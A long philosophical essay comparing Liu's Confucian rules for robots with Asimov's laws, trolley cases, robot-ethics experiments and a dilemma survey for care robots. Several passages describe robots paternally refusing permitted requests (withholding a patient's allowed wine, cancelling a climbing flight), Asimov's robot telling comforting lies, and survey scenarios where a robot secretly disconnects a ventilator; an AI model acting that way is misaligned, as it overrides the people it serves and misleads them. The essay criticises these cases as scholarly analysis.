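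Zhu and colleagues' proposal has a clear advantage over Liu's humaneness rule because it considers the effects of months of use. A household robot might instantly grant every innocent request, and its owner might gradually lose patience with his family, who are slower and have wishes of their own. No single request is immoral, so the rule gives the robot no reason to refuse. Asking how daily contact with a robot shapes character, as Zhu and colleagues do, would reveal the problem.

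Deciding what the robot should do about it is much harder. Zhu and colleagues discuss Pak-Hang Wong's example of a feature that would make Amazon's voice assistant Alexa respond only to people who speak politely. They point out that its effect may depend on the relationship, since a girl may react differently when her father ignores a rude request than when a stranger does. A child might also learn only that "please" makes the machine work. The robot would need to drop the requirement when somebody shouted at it to call an ambulance.

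Zhu and colleagues also think a robot might be justified in remonstrating with a person who trusts it, depending on its role, the situation and how well it knows that person. They cite Liu's humaneness rule in support, but they quote it without the request condition, and Hou (侯) reports that Liu's three-rule version already barred robots from deciding for themselves what is good for people. Her rule best supports remonstrance when someone has asked the robot to do wrong, because the robot must refuse anyway and can explain why. Whether such remarks improve anyone has to be tested, and the group's early results showed no increase in self-reflection.

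### Benevolence in healthcare

Humaneness can also be an aim for the people who design and use a robot, rather than a rule the robot applies. Chen and Cheng (2024) take this approach in *The Concept of “Benevolent Art” and the Realisation of the Value of “Benevolence”*. They start from the traditional Chinese idea that medicine is a benevolent art (*ren shu*), where "benevolence" translates *ren*. In their account, benevolence is the source of the art and determines what medical skill is for. They recommend that designers of healthcare robots put values first, pay attention to how medical staff actually work, and consider the public's health.

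This covers the ordinary help that Liu's rule omits. Bringing a patient water is benevolent even if it does nothing for his character, and designers can plan for it without giving the robot any theory of moral improvement. Attention to medical practice also helps designers notice effects they would miss if they watched only the robot's task. For example, a robot that lifts patients safely but takes twenty minutes to set up may leave nurses with less time to talk to them.

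Liu's rule covers one person's request, so it does not address questions about public health. A hospital might have to choose between one expensive robot that gives a few patients excellent care and five simpler ones that help the whole ward. Chen and Cheng think that benevolence, as it expands in practice, eventually becomes "benevolent government", a term associated with Mencius, who wanted rulers to lower taxes and reduce punishments. Their view gives designers a reason to consider the patients whom the expensive robot would not help.

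But they cannot tell from "put values first" which value should take priority when benevolent aims conflict. If a patient with an infectious disease wants to keep it secret, respect for him and concern for the public favour different designs. Benevolent government is also partly paternal, since Mencius describes the good ruler as a father and mother to the people (1A4). A healthcare robot built on that model might treat competent adults like children. Liu's request condition gives patients some protection against this.

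### Does the request condition prevent paternalism?

The condition can exclude the people who most need moral help, because they often do not ask for it. Wu Tongli's complaint that Liu reduces humaneness to asking permission is partly justified here. A friend who saw the mother lying to her daughter would not wait to be asked before saying something.

But a robot differs from a friend because it may be in the house all day, it doesn't tire of repeating itself, and a company may control what it says. Its unrequested moral advice could become a constant pressure that no friend would have the time or energy to apply. Tolerance is also part of the Confucian tradition. Seok lists "other-tolerating dispositions" among the features of Confucian moral agency, alongside emotions that express care for others.

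*Analects* 12.23 suggests a compromise. When Zigong asks about friendship, Confucius tells him to advise his friends loyally and guide them well, but to stop if they will not listen. A robot could follow this by offering help once and accepting the answer. It might ask the mother whether she would like help telling her daughter about the fall, and drop the subject if she said no. This would relax Liu's condition slightly, because the robot would have to notice an opportunity for improvement. The mother would still decide, and the robot could not nag her because it could offer only once.

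The duty to refuse carries a greater danger of paternalism, because the request condition does not restrict that duty. Suppose a man who cannot leave his bed asks his care robot for a second glass of wine, which his doctor allows. The robot predicts that the wine will make him spiteful and self-pitying, so it refuses on the ground that drinking brings out his evil qualities. The robot has not acted without a request, but it has decided how he may spend his evening, since he cannot fetch the bottle himself as a healthy man could. A robot's refusals therefore have more control over people who depend on it more.

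Liu could limit the duty to refuse to projects that wrong other people. The robot would still refuse to help with theft and fraud, but not with a competent adult's private vices. Liu would have to give up the ban on bringing out people's evil qualities, the part of the rule closest to 12.16, but the change seems worth that loss, at least for robots that look after people who cannot do without them. The robot would then bring the man his wine, but if he had asked it last month to help him drink less, it could remind him once.

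## How the Confucian rules compare with Asimov's laws

The man who wants a second glass of wine might be less likely to get it from one of Asimov's robots. The Second Law would require the robot to bring the glass, but the First Law outranks it and forbids the robot to let a person come to harm. Alcohol does some harm even in small amounts, so a robot that took the First Law literally would not serve the wine. Asimov's laws start from harm and make the robot responsible for preventing all of it, while Liu's start from the robot's job.

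### The two sets side by side

| Question | Asimov's laws | Liu's rules |
|---|---|---|
| What comes first? | Preventing harm to human beings, or to humanity as a whole under the Zeroth Law | Fulfilling the assigned role |
| Must the robot obey people? | Yes, any human being, unless obeying would break a higher law | It has no general duty to obey, but its role may require obedience |
| May it let harm happen? | No | Yes, unless its role requires it to step in |
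| Must it protect itself? | Yes, but only after protecting and obeying people | No rule covers this, though its preference function counts damage to itself as bad |
| Must it refuse bad orders? | Only if obeying would lead to a human being's harm | Yes, if obeying would produce immorality or bring out people's evil qualities |

Liu's rules handle bad orders better than Asimov's laws do. Suppose a thief tells a museum's guard robot to unlock a door. Nobody will be injured, so unless losing a painting counts as harm, the Second Law requires the robot to obey. Under Liu's rules, it has two reasons to refuse, because a guard's role is to keep thieves out and the humaneness rule forbids helping with a theft.

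Asimov's laws are clearer about when a robot should risk itself. Liu wants a robot to assign a negative value to damage to its own body, but she does not specify how large that value should be. Under her rules, a firefighting robot would probably enter a burning house because that is its job, but a household robot nearby could not tell whether to go in. Under Asimov's laws, both robots would have to go in if somebody was trapped.

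### Putting the role before harm

Liu's order leaves people freer to run their own lives. According to Philosophy Now's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, the First Law might oblige robots to roam the world trying to prevent harm, and might lead a robot personal assistant to interfere with its owner's risky plans. If a woman asked such an assistant to book a climbing holiday, it might cancel her flight. An assistant that followed the role rule would book the holiday, because judging whether she should climb is not part of its job.

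A role can resemble a standing order from whoever assigns it, which makes Liu's rules close to Asimov's laws with obedience ranked above preventing harm. Asimov had good reason to avoid this ranking, because anyone entitled to give such a robot orders could order it to kill. Earp and colleagues' proposal to limit what users can order would reduce this danger if Liu built the limits into every role. A ban on doing serious harm would then effectively come first, as it does in Asimov's laws. The main remaining difference would be that Asimov's robot is also responsible for harm it fails to prevent.

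### Liu's case against Asimov

Liu's main objection concerns this responsibility for inaction. If a runaway trolley is about to kill five people and a robot can divert it towards one, the robot breaks the First Law whatever it does. Diverting the trolley would injure the one, and doing nothing would allow the five to come to harm.

The laws are less rigid in Asimov's fiction than in this argument, which treats the First Law as an absolute prohibition. The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers explains in Robohub's *Beyond Asimov* (2016) that the early stories treat the laws as forces of varying strength, which can balance each other in unintended ways. In "Runaround", a robot called Speedy is ordered to fetch selenium from a dangerous place. Its drive to obey and its drive to survive cancel out, so it circles the selenium without collecting it. According to another Robohub article, the people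 in charge of Speedy solve the problem by putting themselves in danger and telling the robot that they will die without the selenium. Asimov therefore knew that his laws could paralyse a robot, but he thought that a strong enough reason on one side would free it, and a choice between five lives and one might provide such a reason.

Liu also attacks the Zeroth Law, which allows a robot to harm individuals for the sake of humanity. She imagines a few people who carry a virus that could wipe out humankind, and says the robot would be obliged to eliminate them. She adds that "humanity" is an abstract notion people have used to justify eugenics and ethnic cleansing.

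Her example proves a little less than she thinks, because the First Law still applies wherever it does not conflict with the Zeroth. A robot that could protect humanity by isolating the carriers would have to do that instead of killing them. But her worry is justified, because the Zeroth Law does not specify how certain the robot must be that isolation would fail. A robot that overestimated the danger could kill people unnecessarily and still believe it had followed the law.

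### The robot that dithered

Liu cites an experiment with real robots as evidence that Asimov's laws fail in practice. *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes the A-robot, named after Asimov. (This Liu is Wenguo Liu, a roboticist in Bristol.) The A-robot was an e-puck, a small wheeled robot, connected to a laptop running a simulator. Every half second, the simulator predicted the results of about 30 possible moves over the next ten seconds.

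The team illustrated the method with a robot and a human near a hole. Each move gets a danger score for the robot and one for the human, from 0 for safe to 10 for fatal. If the robot stands still or turns left, it scores 0 but the human falls into the hole and scores 10. If it drives straight ahead, both score 10. If it turns right, it bumps into the human at low speed before she reaches the hole, and both score 4.

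Under its ethical rule, the A-robot chooses a move that is safe for itself when all its moves leave the human equally safe. Otherwise it chooses the move least dangerous for the human, even at some risk to itself. In this example it turns right.

In the experiment a second e-puck, the H-robot, played the human. The hole was a virtual square, 60 cm on each side, which the H-robot could not detect. The team ran three trials:

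1. The A-robot drove to its goal alone and avoided the hole every time.
2. The H-robot drove towards the hole, and the A-robot headed it off every time.
3. Two H-robots drove towards the hole from equal distances, and the A-robot had to deal with both.

In the third trial, the A-robot rescued at least one H-robot in about 58% of 33 runs. Winfield (2014), in *On internal models part 2 ethical robot*, reports that it rescued only one in 16 runs, both in 3 and neither in 14.

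In the 14 failures, the A-robot often had enough time to rescue one H-robot. It started towards one, detected danger to the other, changed course and lost the time it needed. Winfield (2025) recalls a run in which it could easily have intercepted one H-robot but let both fall in. The successes were partly luck, because the robots never started in exactly the same positions or at exactly the same moment, so the simulator sometimes detected danger to one H-robot first. The researchers decided against adding a rule for breaking ties because they thought it needed an ethical justification, not an engineering one.

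Liu concludes that the failures demonstrate "the inadequacy" of Asimov's laws in more complex situations. But they offer little support for her main argument, which concerns conflicts like the trolley case, where the robot can save five people only by killing someone else. The A-robot failed because it kept switching between two good options. It could rescue either H-robot without pushing the other into the hole, so the First Law gave it no reason to hold back.

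A coin toss would probably have prevented most of the failures, provided the robot stuck to the result. A reader commenting on Winfield's post quotes a passage, which they attribute to Asimov's novel *The Robots of Dawn*, in which advanced robots compare the misery that each choice would cause. If there is an exact tie, the robots choose at random and then do not hesitate.

The A-robot's rule also differs from the First Law, which forbids injuring people outright. The robot compares danger scores and treats a collision as one more number, though Winfield and colleagues thought the rule and the law matched remarkably well. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot*, Winfield describes the design as consequentialist and says it is much harder to see how to build a robot with virtue ethics, which is what Liu wants.

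It is also doubtful that Liu's own rules would have done better. A Confucian lifeguard robot would have a duty to rescue both H-robots, and Liu, like the experimenters, gives no rule for choosing between them. A Confucian robot with some other job would have no duty to rescue either of them. It would never dither, but if it kept to its job it would save none of the 66 H-robots in the third trial, whereas the dithering A-robot saved 22.

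### The switch and the footbridge

Liu compares four kinds of robot by their answers to the trolley problem. In the switch case the robot can pull a lever to divert the trolley from five people to one, and in the footbridge case it can save the five only by pushing a man into the trolley's path.

Her Kantian robot must choose only options that could be a universal law for other robots, and must never treat humanity simply as a means. Her utilitarian robot has only one rule, which is to do the most good or prevent the greater harm.

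| Robot | Switch case | Footbridge case |
|---|---|---|
| Asimovian | Every option is forbidden | Every option is forbidden |
| Kantian | Probably too paralysed to act | Does not push the man |
| Utilitarian | Diverts the trolley | Pushes the man |
| Confucian driver or railway worker | Diverts the trolley | Does not push the man |
| Confucian bystander | Does not divert the trolley | Does not push the man |

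Liu does not state the two utilitarian verdicts, but they follow from the rule if the robot is confident that the man's body would stop the trolley.

Her criticism of the Kantian robot is too harsh, because only her first Kantian rule prevents it from acting in the switch case. On its own, the second rule allows the robot to divert the trolley, because the person on the other track is not a means of saving the five, who would survive even if that track were empty. The same rule forbids pushing the man off the footbridge, because the robot would be using his body to stop the trolley.

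Most people respond the same way. The psychologist Joshua Greene, whom Liu cites, argues that they refuse to push because killing someone at close quarters provokes a much stronger emotion than hitting a switch.

### Do the Confucian verdicts fit together?

In Liu's account of the trolley problem, a robot driving the trolley must cause "the least harm possible", so it compares one death with five. A robot bystander must avoid inflicting harm, so it leaves the lever alone regardless of how many people are on each track.

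A single principle, that a robot should minimise the harm it inflicts itself, might explain both verdicts. A robot driving the trolley will kill either five people or one, so it chooses one. A robot bystander will kill one person if it acts and nobody if it doesn't, so it does nothing. The principle fits the own-acts reading of the reciprocity rule and also explains why nobody pushes the man.

But Liu gives the same duty to a robot railway worker standing at the lever. The robot did not start the trolley and is not driving it, so the robot would inflict no harm by doing nothing. It has to divert the trolley because its role includes a duty to minimise harm on the railway, whoever causes it.

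The duty to minimise deaths creates a problem in the footbridge case, where Liu's robot is a safety inspector watching the trolley traffic. If a railway worker must minimise deaths at the lever, a safety inspector presumably must do the same on the bridge, which means pushing the man. The reciprocity rule counts against this, but the role rule comes first. Liu nevertheless says that a Confucian robot would not push him, whatever its role. According to 侯's summary of the 2017 version, she held that pushing him would violate all three of her rules. It is difficult to see how pushing him violates a safety inspector's role, or how it violates the humaneness rule, since nobody has asked the robot for help.

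Liu's best answer is probably that a role permits some means and excludes others. The lever is railway equipment, so operating it is part of a railway worker's job, but using a passer-by to stop the trolley is not part of any job. This is plausible, but her rules contain no such limit on means. The closest thing in her chapter is the second Kantian rule.

In the bystander case, Liu's robot would not pull the lever to divert the trolley, though most people would. Liu accepts that its decision would differ from "the intuitive choice of most humans", and attributes this to the unconscious emotional struggles that people have in the footbridge case and the robot does not. But the robot's decision matches most people's there and differs from theirs in the bystander case, where on Greene's account emotion has much less influence.

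An unpopular verdict can still be right. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, who did much to make the trolley problem famous, eventually argued that a bystander may not divert the trolley. Liu also wants robots to be morally better than we are, so she should expect them to disagree with us sometimes. But she cannot rely so heavily on the survey in which people said they would rather not buy a self-driving car that might sacrifice them, because if popular reluctance counts against utilitarian robots, popular disagreement should also count against her verdict on the bystander.

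Wu Tongli's complaint that such dilemmas are too simple also applies here, since a real bystander robot could at least raise the alarm.

### Should a robot prefer to do nothing?

Liu generalises from the bystander case. She thinks we would want robots to "choose inaction over action" when both would harm people. She cites no evidence that people do want this, but the idea has some merit.

Robots make mistakes, and a mistaken rescue can kill. Suppose a robot believes that a trolley is about to hit five people, but its sensors may be wrong and the trolley may stop in time. Diverting the trolley will certainly kill one person. If the danger is real with probability *p*, doing nothing will kill 5*p* people on average, so diverting kills fewer people whenever *p* is above 20%. Even a robot that was right only half the time would save lives on average by diverting, since doing nothing would kill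 an average of 2.5 people. The possibility of error therefore justifies inaction only if the robot is very unreliable, or if people could deliberately deceive it. An attacker could fake the image of five people on a track to make a robot that always diverts trolleys kill someone.

Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson give a different reason for caution in Scientific American's *Robot Be Good*. They think most ethicists would agree about what is permissible in many of the settings where robots will work, and that machines should not make autonomous decisions without such agreement. Philosophers still disagree about the bystander, so the Andersons' principle would leave the lever to a human. If no human can reach it in time, the result is the same as if the robot had chosen not to act. The principle is much easier to follow in a nursing home, where a decision can often wait for a doctor.

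A preference for inaction also requires a way to tell action from inaction. A passerby can leave a lever alone, but a robot that sets the junction for every trolley has to send each one somewhere. It may have chosen a track a minute before five people arrived on it. If leaving that setting unchanged counts as inaction, the result depends on an earlier decision that had nothing to do with them. This may be another reason for Liu to give railway workers a stronger duty than bystanders, though she does not mention it.

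### The Andersons' objection

The Andersons reject Asimov's laws because of what people could do to a robot that obeys them, an objection that does not depend on dilemmas between human lives. In Asimov's 1976 story "The Bicentennial Man", a gang of bullies orders a robot called Andrew to take off his clothes and dismantle himself. The Second Law requires him to obey. He cannot defend himself without harming the bullies, which the First Law forbids, and his duty to protect himself under the Third Law gives way to both. A human friend arrives just in time to save him.

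In *Asimov's "Three Laws of Robotics" and Machine Metaethics*, Anderson argues that the laws are unsatisfactory whatever the moral status of the machine. Asimov's robot Andrew meets most or all of the conditions that philosophers have proposed for having rights, so it is immoral to make him a slave to human beings. Even if real machines fall short of Andrew and have no rights, she thinks it is wrong to program them with the laws. One could support this second claim with Kant's argument that cruelty towards animals makes people crueller to one another, since a law that requires a robot to cooperate with its tormentors gives them practice at cruelty. Anderson and Anderson (2011) make the case again in *The Unacceptability of Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics*.

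Liu's robot would do better against the bullies. It has no general duty to obey strangers, and it could not do its job after dismantling itself. Obeying them would also bring out their worst qualities, so the humaneness rule requires it to refuse. The reciprocity rule would also let it run away, because disappointing the bullies is not the worst thing it could do to them.

Liu's rules are also open to the charge that they make robots slaves. In Asimov's "The Bicentennial Man", the robot Andrew asks for his freedom, and a judge grants it because he can understand freedom and wants it. A robot bound by Liu's role rule would have to put its assigned role above a wish for freedom. Liu can reply that her robots have no desires, so none of them will ask to be free. If they ever came to have desires, the role rule would be as hard to defend as Asimov's Second Law.

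The Andersons would replace fixed rankings with *prima facie* duties, which a robot should normally fulfil but which a stronger duty can override. They tried this on Nao, a humanoid robot that reminds patients to take their medicine. It balances the good the medicine would do, the harm that might follow from missing it, and respect for the patient's decision. A doctor enters how much harm could result and how soon. The robot accepts a refusal at first, repeats the reminder as the danger grows, and notifies the doctor only when the patient could suffer harm or lose considerable benefit.

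When a patient refuses medicine, neither Asimov's laws nor Liu's rules account easily for change over time. The First Law gives a robot a reason to press the patient as soon as missing a dose could do him any harm. Liu's role rule requires the robot to do a carer's job, but that job includes both giving medicine and respecting refusals. Weighing the duties handles change over time much better, though someone still has to decide how much each one counts.

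### Is the Confucian set better?

Liu considers her model superior to all three rivals. She claims that the reciprocity rule covers more kinds of bad outcome than the First Law and weighs them more flexibly, but this depends on how one reads "harm". In Asimov's story "Liar!", which Kuipers also discusses, a telepathic robot takes the First Law to cover hurt feelings, so it tells people what they want to hear. It fails to foresee the greater harm they will suffer when the truth comes out.

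The same robot could go wrong under Liu's rules. The reciprocity rule explicitly mentions displeasure, and a painful truth might well be what someone least wants to hear. The trustworthiness rule would restrain the robot, but Liu allows lies that a virtuous person would tell. Her rules need as much interpretation as Asimov's, and applying the role rule also means working out what each job requires. Kuipers thinks no simple, fixed set of moral rules can be adequate for robots or people.

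Liu's rules avoid Asimov's deadlock by permitting inaction, which is not especially Confucian. Deleting the words about inaction from the First Law would have the same result. A robot following the shortened law would neither pull the lever nor push the man, exactly like the Confucian bystander.

Asimov explored this change in another story, "Little Lost Robot". The robot psychologist Susan Calvin warns that a robot with the shortened law could release a heavy weight above a person, knowing it could catch the weight before it harmed anyone. The robot could then decide not to catch it and let it hit the person.

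Liu's role rule gives some protection here that the shortened First Law does not. A robot that lifts weights on a building site has a duty to handle them safely, which includes catching one it has released. In such cases the role requires the robot to act, as Asimov's clause about inaction would, without making it responsible for every danger. But if somebody else dropped the weight, a robot that was only passing would have no duty to catch it, just as it would have no duty to save the child at the well.

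## Teaching the virtues through human judgments

A robot cannot follow a rule about being trustworthy or humane without information about how trustworthy and humane people behave. Liu expects this information to come from a databank of what virtuous people "have done or would do". Her 2023 chapter does not specify what an entry should contain, who should collect the entries or how a robot should find the right one.

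### What goes into the databank

Suppose a nurse finds a patient crying at night and sits with him for ten minutes before giving him his tablets. To teach a robot about kindness, a record of the visit would have to describe the patient's state, what else the nurse could have done and why she stayed, as well as the tablets and the time. Somebody would have to ask her for her reasons, because a camera could not capture them.

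Somebody also has to decide which people are virtuous, and the *Analects* suggests that a record of conduct may not be enough. In 5.19, Confucius calls the prime minister Ziwen loyal. When a disciple asks whether Ziwen was also humane, Confucius replies, in the usual translation, that he does not know. An engineer labelling entries for Liu's databank would have the same difficulty judging virtue from conduct.

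The words "would do" allow an easier method, in which a designer describes an imaginary situation and asks people how a robot should respond. Liu had started doing this before the chapter came out, although she asked the general public rather than people selected for their virtue.

### Sixty dilemmas

Liu and Yu Bai, a computer engineer at her university, launched an online survey on March 9, 2022, in English, Spanish, and traditional and simplified Chinese. It contains four sets of 15 dilemmas. Liu estimated that each set would take about ten minutes, so all 60 questions would take about 40 minutes. Participants also give their age, sex, location and cultural background, and say whether they work in health care or disaster response.

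| Set | What people decide | Considerations in conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Assisted suicide | Whether a care robot should help someone to die | Obeying the owner, against avoiding harm and keeping the law |
| Lying | Whether a robot may cover up for its owner or tell white lies | Loyalty against honesty |
| Rescue | Whom a robot should save first | Numbers, chance of survival, age, gender, social status and merit |
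| Immoral orders | Whether a disaster robot should follow an order that it judges to be wrong | Obedience against the robot's own ethical standards |

The people in the assisted suicide set include a healthy man of 92 who no longer wants to live, a woman of 72 with terminal cancer, and a severely depressed man of 28. In another case, a woman in a vegetative state had often told her robot that she would never want to be on a ventilator. Her family wants to keep her alive, and participants decide whether the robot should secretly disconnect her. In a different kind of case, a bad-tempered woman of 94 lies unconscious on her bathroom floor. Her children, who bought the robot, tell it to leave her alone, and participants decide whether it should disobey and get help.

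Liu's rules already answer many of these questions. A care robot that kept to its role could not help the woman with cancer to die, and it would have to call an ambulance for the woman on the bathroom floor. If most participants wanted the robot to help the woman with cancer to die, Liu would have to change the carer's role or conclude that the majority was wrong. Her 2023 chapter gives no guidance on how to choose.

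The survey also uses "loyalty" differently from the role rule. In the lying set, it means loyalty to the robot's "master", even one who is breaking the law and wants the robot to cover it up. Choosing honesty over loyalty in these cases therefore does not mean ranking trustworthiness above faithfulness to a role.

Liu (2022) presented part of the survey's results in *Human-in-the-Loop Ethical AI for Care Robots and Confucian Virtue Ethics*, a paper given at a social robotics conference in Florence that December. She also explained how Confucian virtue ethics could meet people's expectations of care robots. Neither the paper's abstract nor the project's home page gives a sample size or percentages.

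### From answers to a trained robot

Liu and Bai's website at California State University, Fullerton, *Human-in-the-Loop Ethical AI for Social Robots*, describes the answers as training data for supervised learning. In this method, a program receives many examples labelled with the desired answer and adjusts itself until its own answers match. It can then respond to cases nobody has labelled.

Sixty dilemmas are very few for this purpose, and they differ in too many ways at once. If most people would help the woman with cancer but not the healthy man, the program could not determine whether people were responding to her illness, her pain or her age. It would need pairs of cases that differ in only one respect, such as the same woman at 72 and at 92. Asking hundreds of people the same 60 questions would give a better estimate of public opinion about those cases but would not solve this problem.

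The survey is also only the first step in a human-in-the-loop design. After training, the robot would have to face new dilemmas, preferably ones it was unsure about, and people would have to correct the answers it proposed. Otherwise it would keep whatever mistakes it had learned from the survey.

Even with such corrections, the robot might decide alone when a patient asked it for a lethal dose at three in the morning. Di Toro discusses a stricter version from Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan theologian who thinks ethics cannot emerge from data and wants people to remain part of the decision itself. His version would be too slow for many rescues, but it seems much better for assisted suicide, where a wrong decision is irreversible and there is usually time to consult somebody.

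Language models make it fairly easy to compare Liu's rules with the public's judgments. A designer could put the seven rules in one copy's instructions, train another copy of the same model on people's answers, and give both new dilemmas. The designer would need a third, unmodified copy, because the model might have given the same answers without the rules or the training. The first two copies ought to give the same answer about calling an ambulance for the woman on the bathroom floor. If their answers about the woman with cancer differed, the designer would still have to decide which was right.

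### Keeping people's disagreements

Liu does not want training to give every robot the same morality. In Di Toro's summary of the 2022 paper, the Confucian idea of harmony lets designers preserve the ethical diversity found among humans. *Analects* 13.23 contrasts the noble person, who harmonizes with others without conforming, with the petty person, who conforms without harmonizing. The *Zuozhuan* compares harmony to a soup, which needs different ingredients, and uniformity to water seasoned with water, which no one would want to eat.

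Ordinary training could easily lose this diversity. Suppose 60% of people want a robot to tell a frightened patient the truth and 40% want it to tell him a white lie. A program that learns the most common answer will always tell the truth, as it would if everybody had agreed. A program that copies the proportions will lie to two in five patients at random, which neither group wanted.

The designers could instead train robots separately for different groups, using the background information that participants provide. This would preserve differences between cultures, but a patient's culture is a poor guide to what he wants. He might want to know his diagnosis even if most people who share his background would prefer not to.

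It would be better for the robot to treat disagreement as a reason to ask its patient. It could usually follow an answer that 98% of people gave, but if they split 60 to 40, it could ask the patient in advance how much he wanted to know. Designers could then use the survey to learn which questions a robot should ask its own patient, and even a fairly small survey could work well for this.

### What can a poll show?

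The survey could show where groups differ. For example, nurses might be much less willing than other people to let a robot help someone die. Designers could then ask the nurses why, and might learn about dangers nobody else had considered.

The results would be a less reliable measure of public opinion. Liu advertised the survey on a blog about Chinese philosophy and asked readers to share it on social media and with students, friends and family. Her participants therefore probably include unusually many people who enjoy philosophical puzzles. Recruiting more participants in the same way would not remove this bias.

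A poll also cannot easily settle which virtue is more important in general. Someone might want the robot to obey the woman with cancer but disobey the children of the woman on the bathroom floor. These answers are consistent, because one order comes from the woman whose life is at stake and the other from people who might like to be rid of their mother. The details of each case influence his answers as much as any ranking of obedience and humaneness.

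Another problem is that supervised learning treats participants' opinions as correct answers. The consent form from California State University, Fullerton states that no question has a "right" answer, which is a sensible way to encourage honesty. But if 70% of participants would let the depressed man of 28 die, a program trained on their answers learns that helping him die is correct.

Liu's aims also seem to conflict. The website describes training robots "to act and think like humans do", although she wants robots to be morally better than humans. She could reply that people judge better than they act. Somebody who lies to his own mother may still give good advice about how a robot should treat someone else's mother, because he would gain nothing if the robot lied to her. This is probably the best defence of the survey, but it works only for failings that come from self-interest. People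 who are prejudiced against the old or the disabled may be just as prejudiced when they judge a stranger's case.

Confucius would probably have wanted to know who was answering the survey. In *Analects* 13.24, Zigong asks about a man whom everyone in his village likes. Confucius replies that this is not enough, and that it would be better if the good villagers liked him and the bad ones disliked him. A survey based on this principle would give more weight to people of good character, but its designers would first have to identify them.

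### Learning from exemplars

Some designers would have a machine learn from exemplars, people it treats as models of virtue. Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu and colleagues developed an early version in 2019. *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (Ramanayake and Nallur, 2024) describes it as a logic-based model that can learn traits by observing exemplars, but only if it already knows which behaviours are associated with a trait.

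Liu draws on the 2019 paper to argue that people may find virtuous robots easier to understand. If a robot has stable traits, people can use them to explain what it did and predict what it will do. A patient who knows his robot is honest and patient can do this without knowing how it calculates.

A machine can copy an exemplar without learning the right trait. A good nurse might wake one patient for his medicine and let another sleep because the second patient's medicine can wait. If the second patient's bed is by the window, a robot copying her might learn to let people near windows sleep. More examples and an explanation from the nurse would help, but the robot could still misunderstand a situation unlike any it had seen.

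Ramanayake and Nallur worry that systems relying only on learning lose the consistency that makes virtues useful. They point out that a neural network trained on care workers' behaviour may act inconsistently even in situations from its training data. It would then lack the stable traits that attracted Liu to virtue ethics. Ramanayake and Nallur therefore combine learning with a character that people set in advance.

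### A robot with an adjustable character

Ramanayake and Nallur tested their design in a computer simulation of a robot that reminds an elderly resident to take medicine. If the resident acknowledges the reminder but does not take the medicine, the robot can remind him again, record the missed dose, or alert a care worker. Its built-in rules require it to obey the resident, and to report him when this happens.

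The robot scores each option separately for the resident's wellbeing and his autonomy. Obeying him scores 1 for autonomy, recording the missed dose scores 0.5, and reporting him scores −0.7. Each follow-up reminder lowers the autonomy score by 0.1, so the robot treats the seventh as an intrusion equal to reporting him.

The robot also looks up the three most similar cases in a small databank. An elder-care practitioner with more than ten years' experience has judged whether each response in those cases was acceptable, and recorded whether that judgment was meant to protect wellbeing or autonomy. The robot may break one of its rules only if these judgments support it and the action fits the robot's character. Three settings define that character: how much the robot values autonomy, how much it values wellbeing, and how much risk it will take.

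Ramanayake and Nallur compared four characters in six cases, which differed in how important the medicine was and how many doses the resident had already missed. The results for three of the cases show how much the settings changed:

| Robot's character | Minor medicine, no earlier doses missed | Minor medicine, two doses missed | Vital medicine, no earlier doses missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values autonomy, avoids risk | Keeps reminding him | Keeps reminding him | Alerts a care worker |
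| Values autonomy, accepts risk | Reminds him, then records the missed dose | Reminds him once, then records the missed dose | Alerts a care worker |
| Moderate on all three settings | Reminds him, then records the missed dose | Keeps reminding him | Alerts a care worker |
| Values wellbeing, accepts risk | Reminds him, then alerts a care worker | Alerts a care worker | Alerts a care worker |

The robots differed about missed doses of a minor medicine, such as a painkiller. They all called for help when a missed dose of a vital medicine, such as insulin, could be fatal, because the expert's judgments supported the rule about reporting. This is a good way to allow moral diversity, since people can choose a robot that suits them and any robot they choose will still call for help when their life is at risk.

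The cautious robot shows how a robot's settings can go wrong. It gave weight to autonomy but treated merely recording a missed dose as too risky, so it kept reminding the resident about a painkiller he evidently did not want. Few residents would feel that this respected their autonomy.

Two ethicists rated all four robots in all six cases from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 5 (highly acceptable). Their 48 ratings average about 4.1, and only one is below 3. But Ramanayake and Nallur asked them to take each robot's character into account. One ethicist gave the two robots that strongly favored autonomy only 3 in a case where they alerted a care worker, reasoning that robots with that character should have overridden the expert. So the ratings partly measure whether a robot acted in character, which a robot with a bad character could also do.

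Ramanayake and Nallur admit that their settings are crude. A care home could not set the robot to report a missed painkiller immediately but only record a missed dose of blood pressure medicine, because any setting strict enough for the painkiller would also be strict about the more important drug. Changing the expert's cases could correct some behaviour, and the robot can list the cases that influenced a decision, which would at least show which ones to check.

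Nothing in the simulation is specifically Confucian, but Liu could adapt the design. The settings could represent humaneness and loyalty to a role, and judgments about her dilemmas could fill the databank. She would have to decide whether to collect those judgments from the public or from experienced carers. For dilemmas about medicine, carers seem the better choice, because they have seen what happens to people who miss their doses.

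Somebody must also choose the settings. Ramanayake and Nallur mostly imagine a care home choosing them, while Oliver Bendel and Marc Heimann would let the people receiving care choose. Robophilosophy's *The Latest Findings in Social Robotics* describes their "morality menu" for a care robot called Lio. Such a menu would suit a patient who wanted blunt answers about his health, because the choice mainly affects him. It would need limits when a setting affected someone else. Otherwise, the mother who took money from her daughter's account could switch off her robot's honesty.

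## Experiments with robots that appeal to roles

If an owner cannot switch off her robot's honesty, the robot will sometimes refuse to lie for her and will need to give a reply. It could tell her that lying is wrong, or that a good carer would not deceive her family. Qin Zhu, Tom Williams, Ruchen Wen and their colleagues study how such replies affect people. They decide in advance what is right, write the robot's words, and measure what people do or think afterwards. Their experiments therefore test the effect of role-based wording. No robot in them uses Liu's rules to make decisions, so they do not test whether a robot governed by those rules decides well.

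### Turning a role into a reply

Williams, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *The Confucian Matador*, imagine someone asking a robot to fetch a wallet from a nearby desk, where its owner has left it unattended. The robot can refuse in two ways:

- It can cite a general prohibition: "I cannot do that because that would be stealing, and stealing is wrong."
- It can name a role, by saying that the wallet belongs to its friend Sean and that "a good friend would not do that".

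To give the role-based reply, the robot has to identify the people involved, including Sean, who may not be in the room. It then works out its relationship to each of them and what that relationship requires in this situation. If the request conflicts with a requirement, the robot refuses and names the role.

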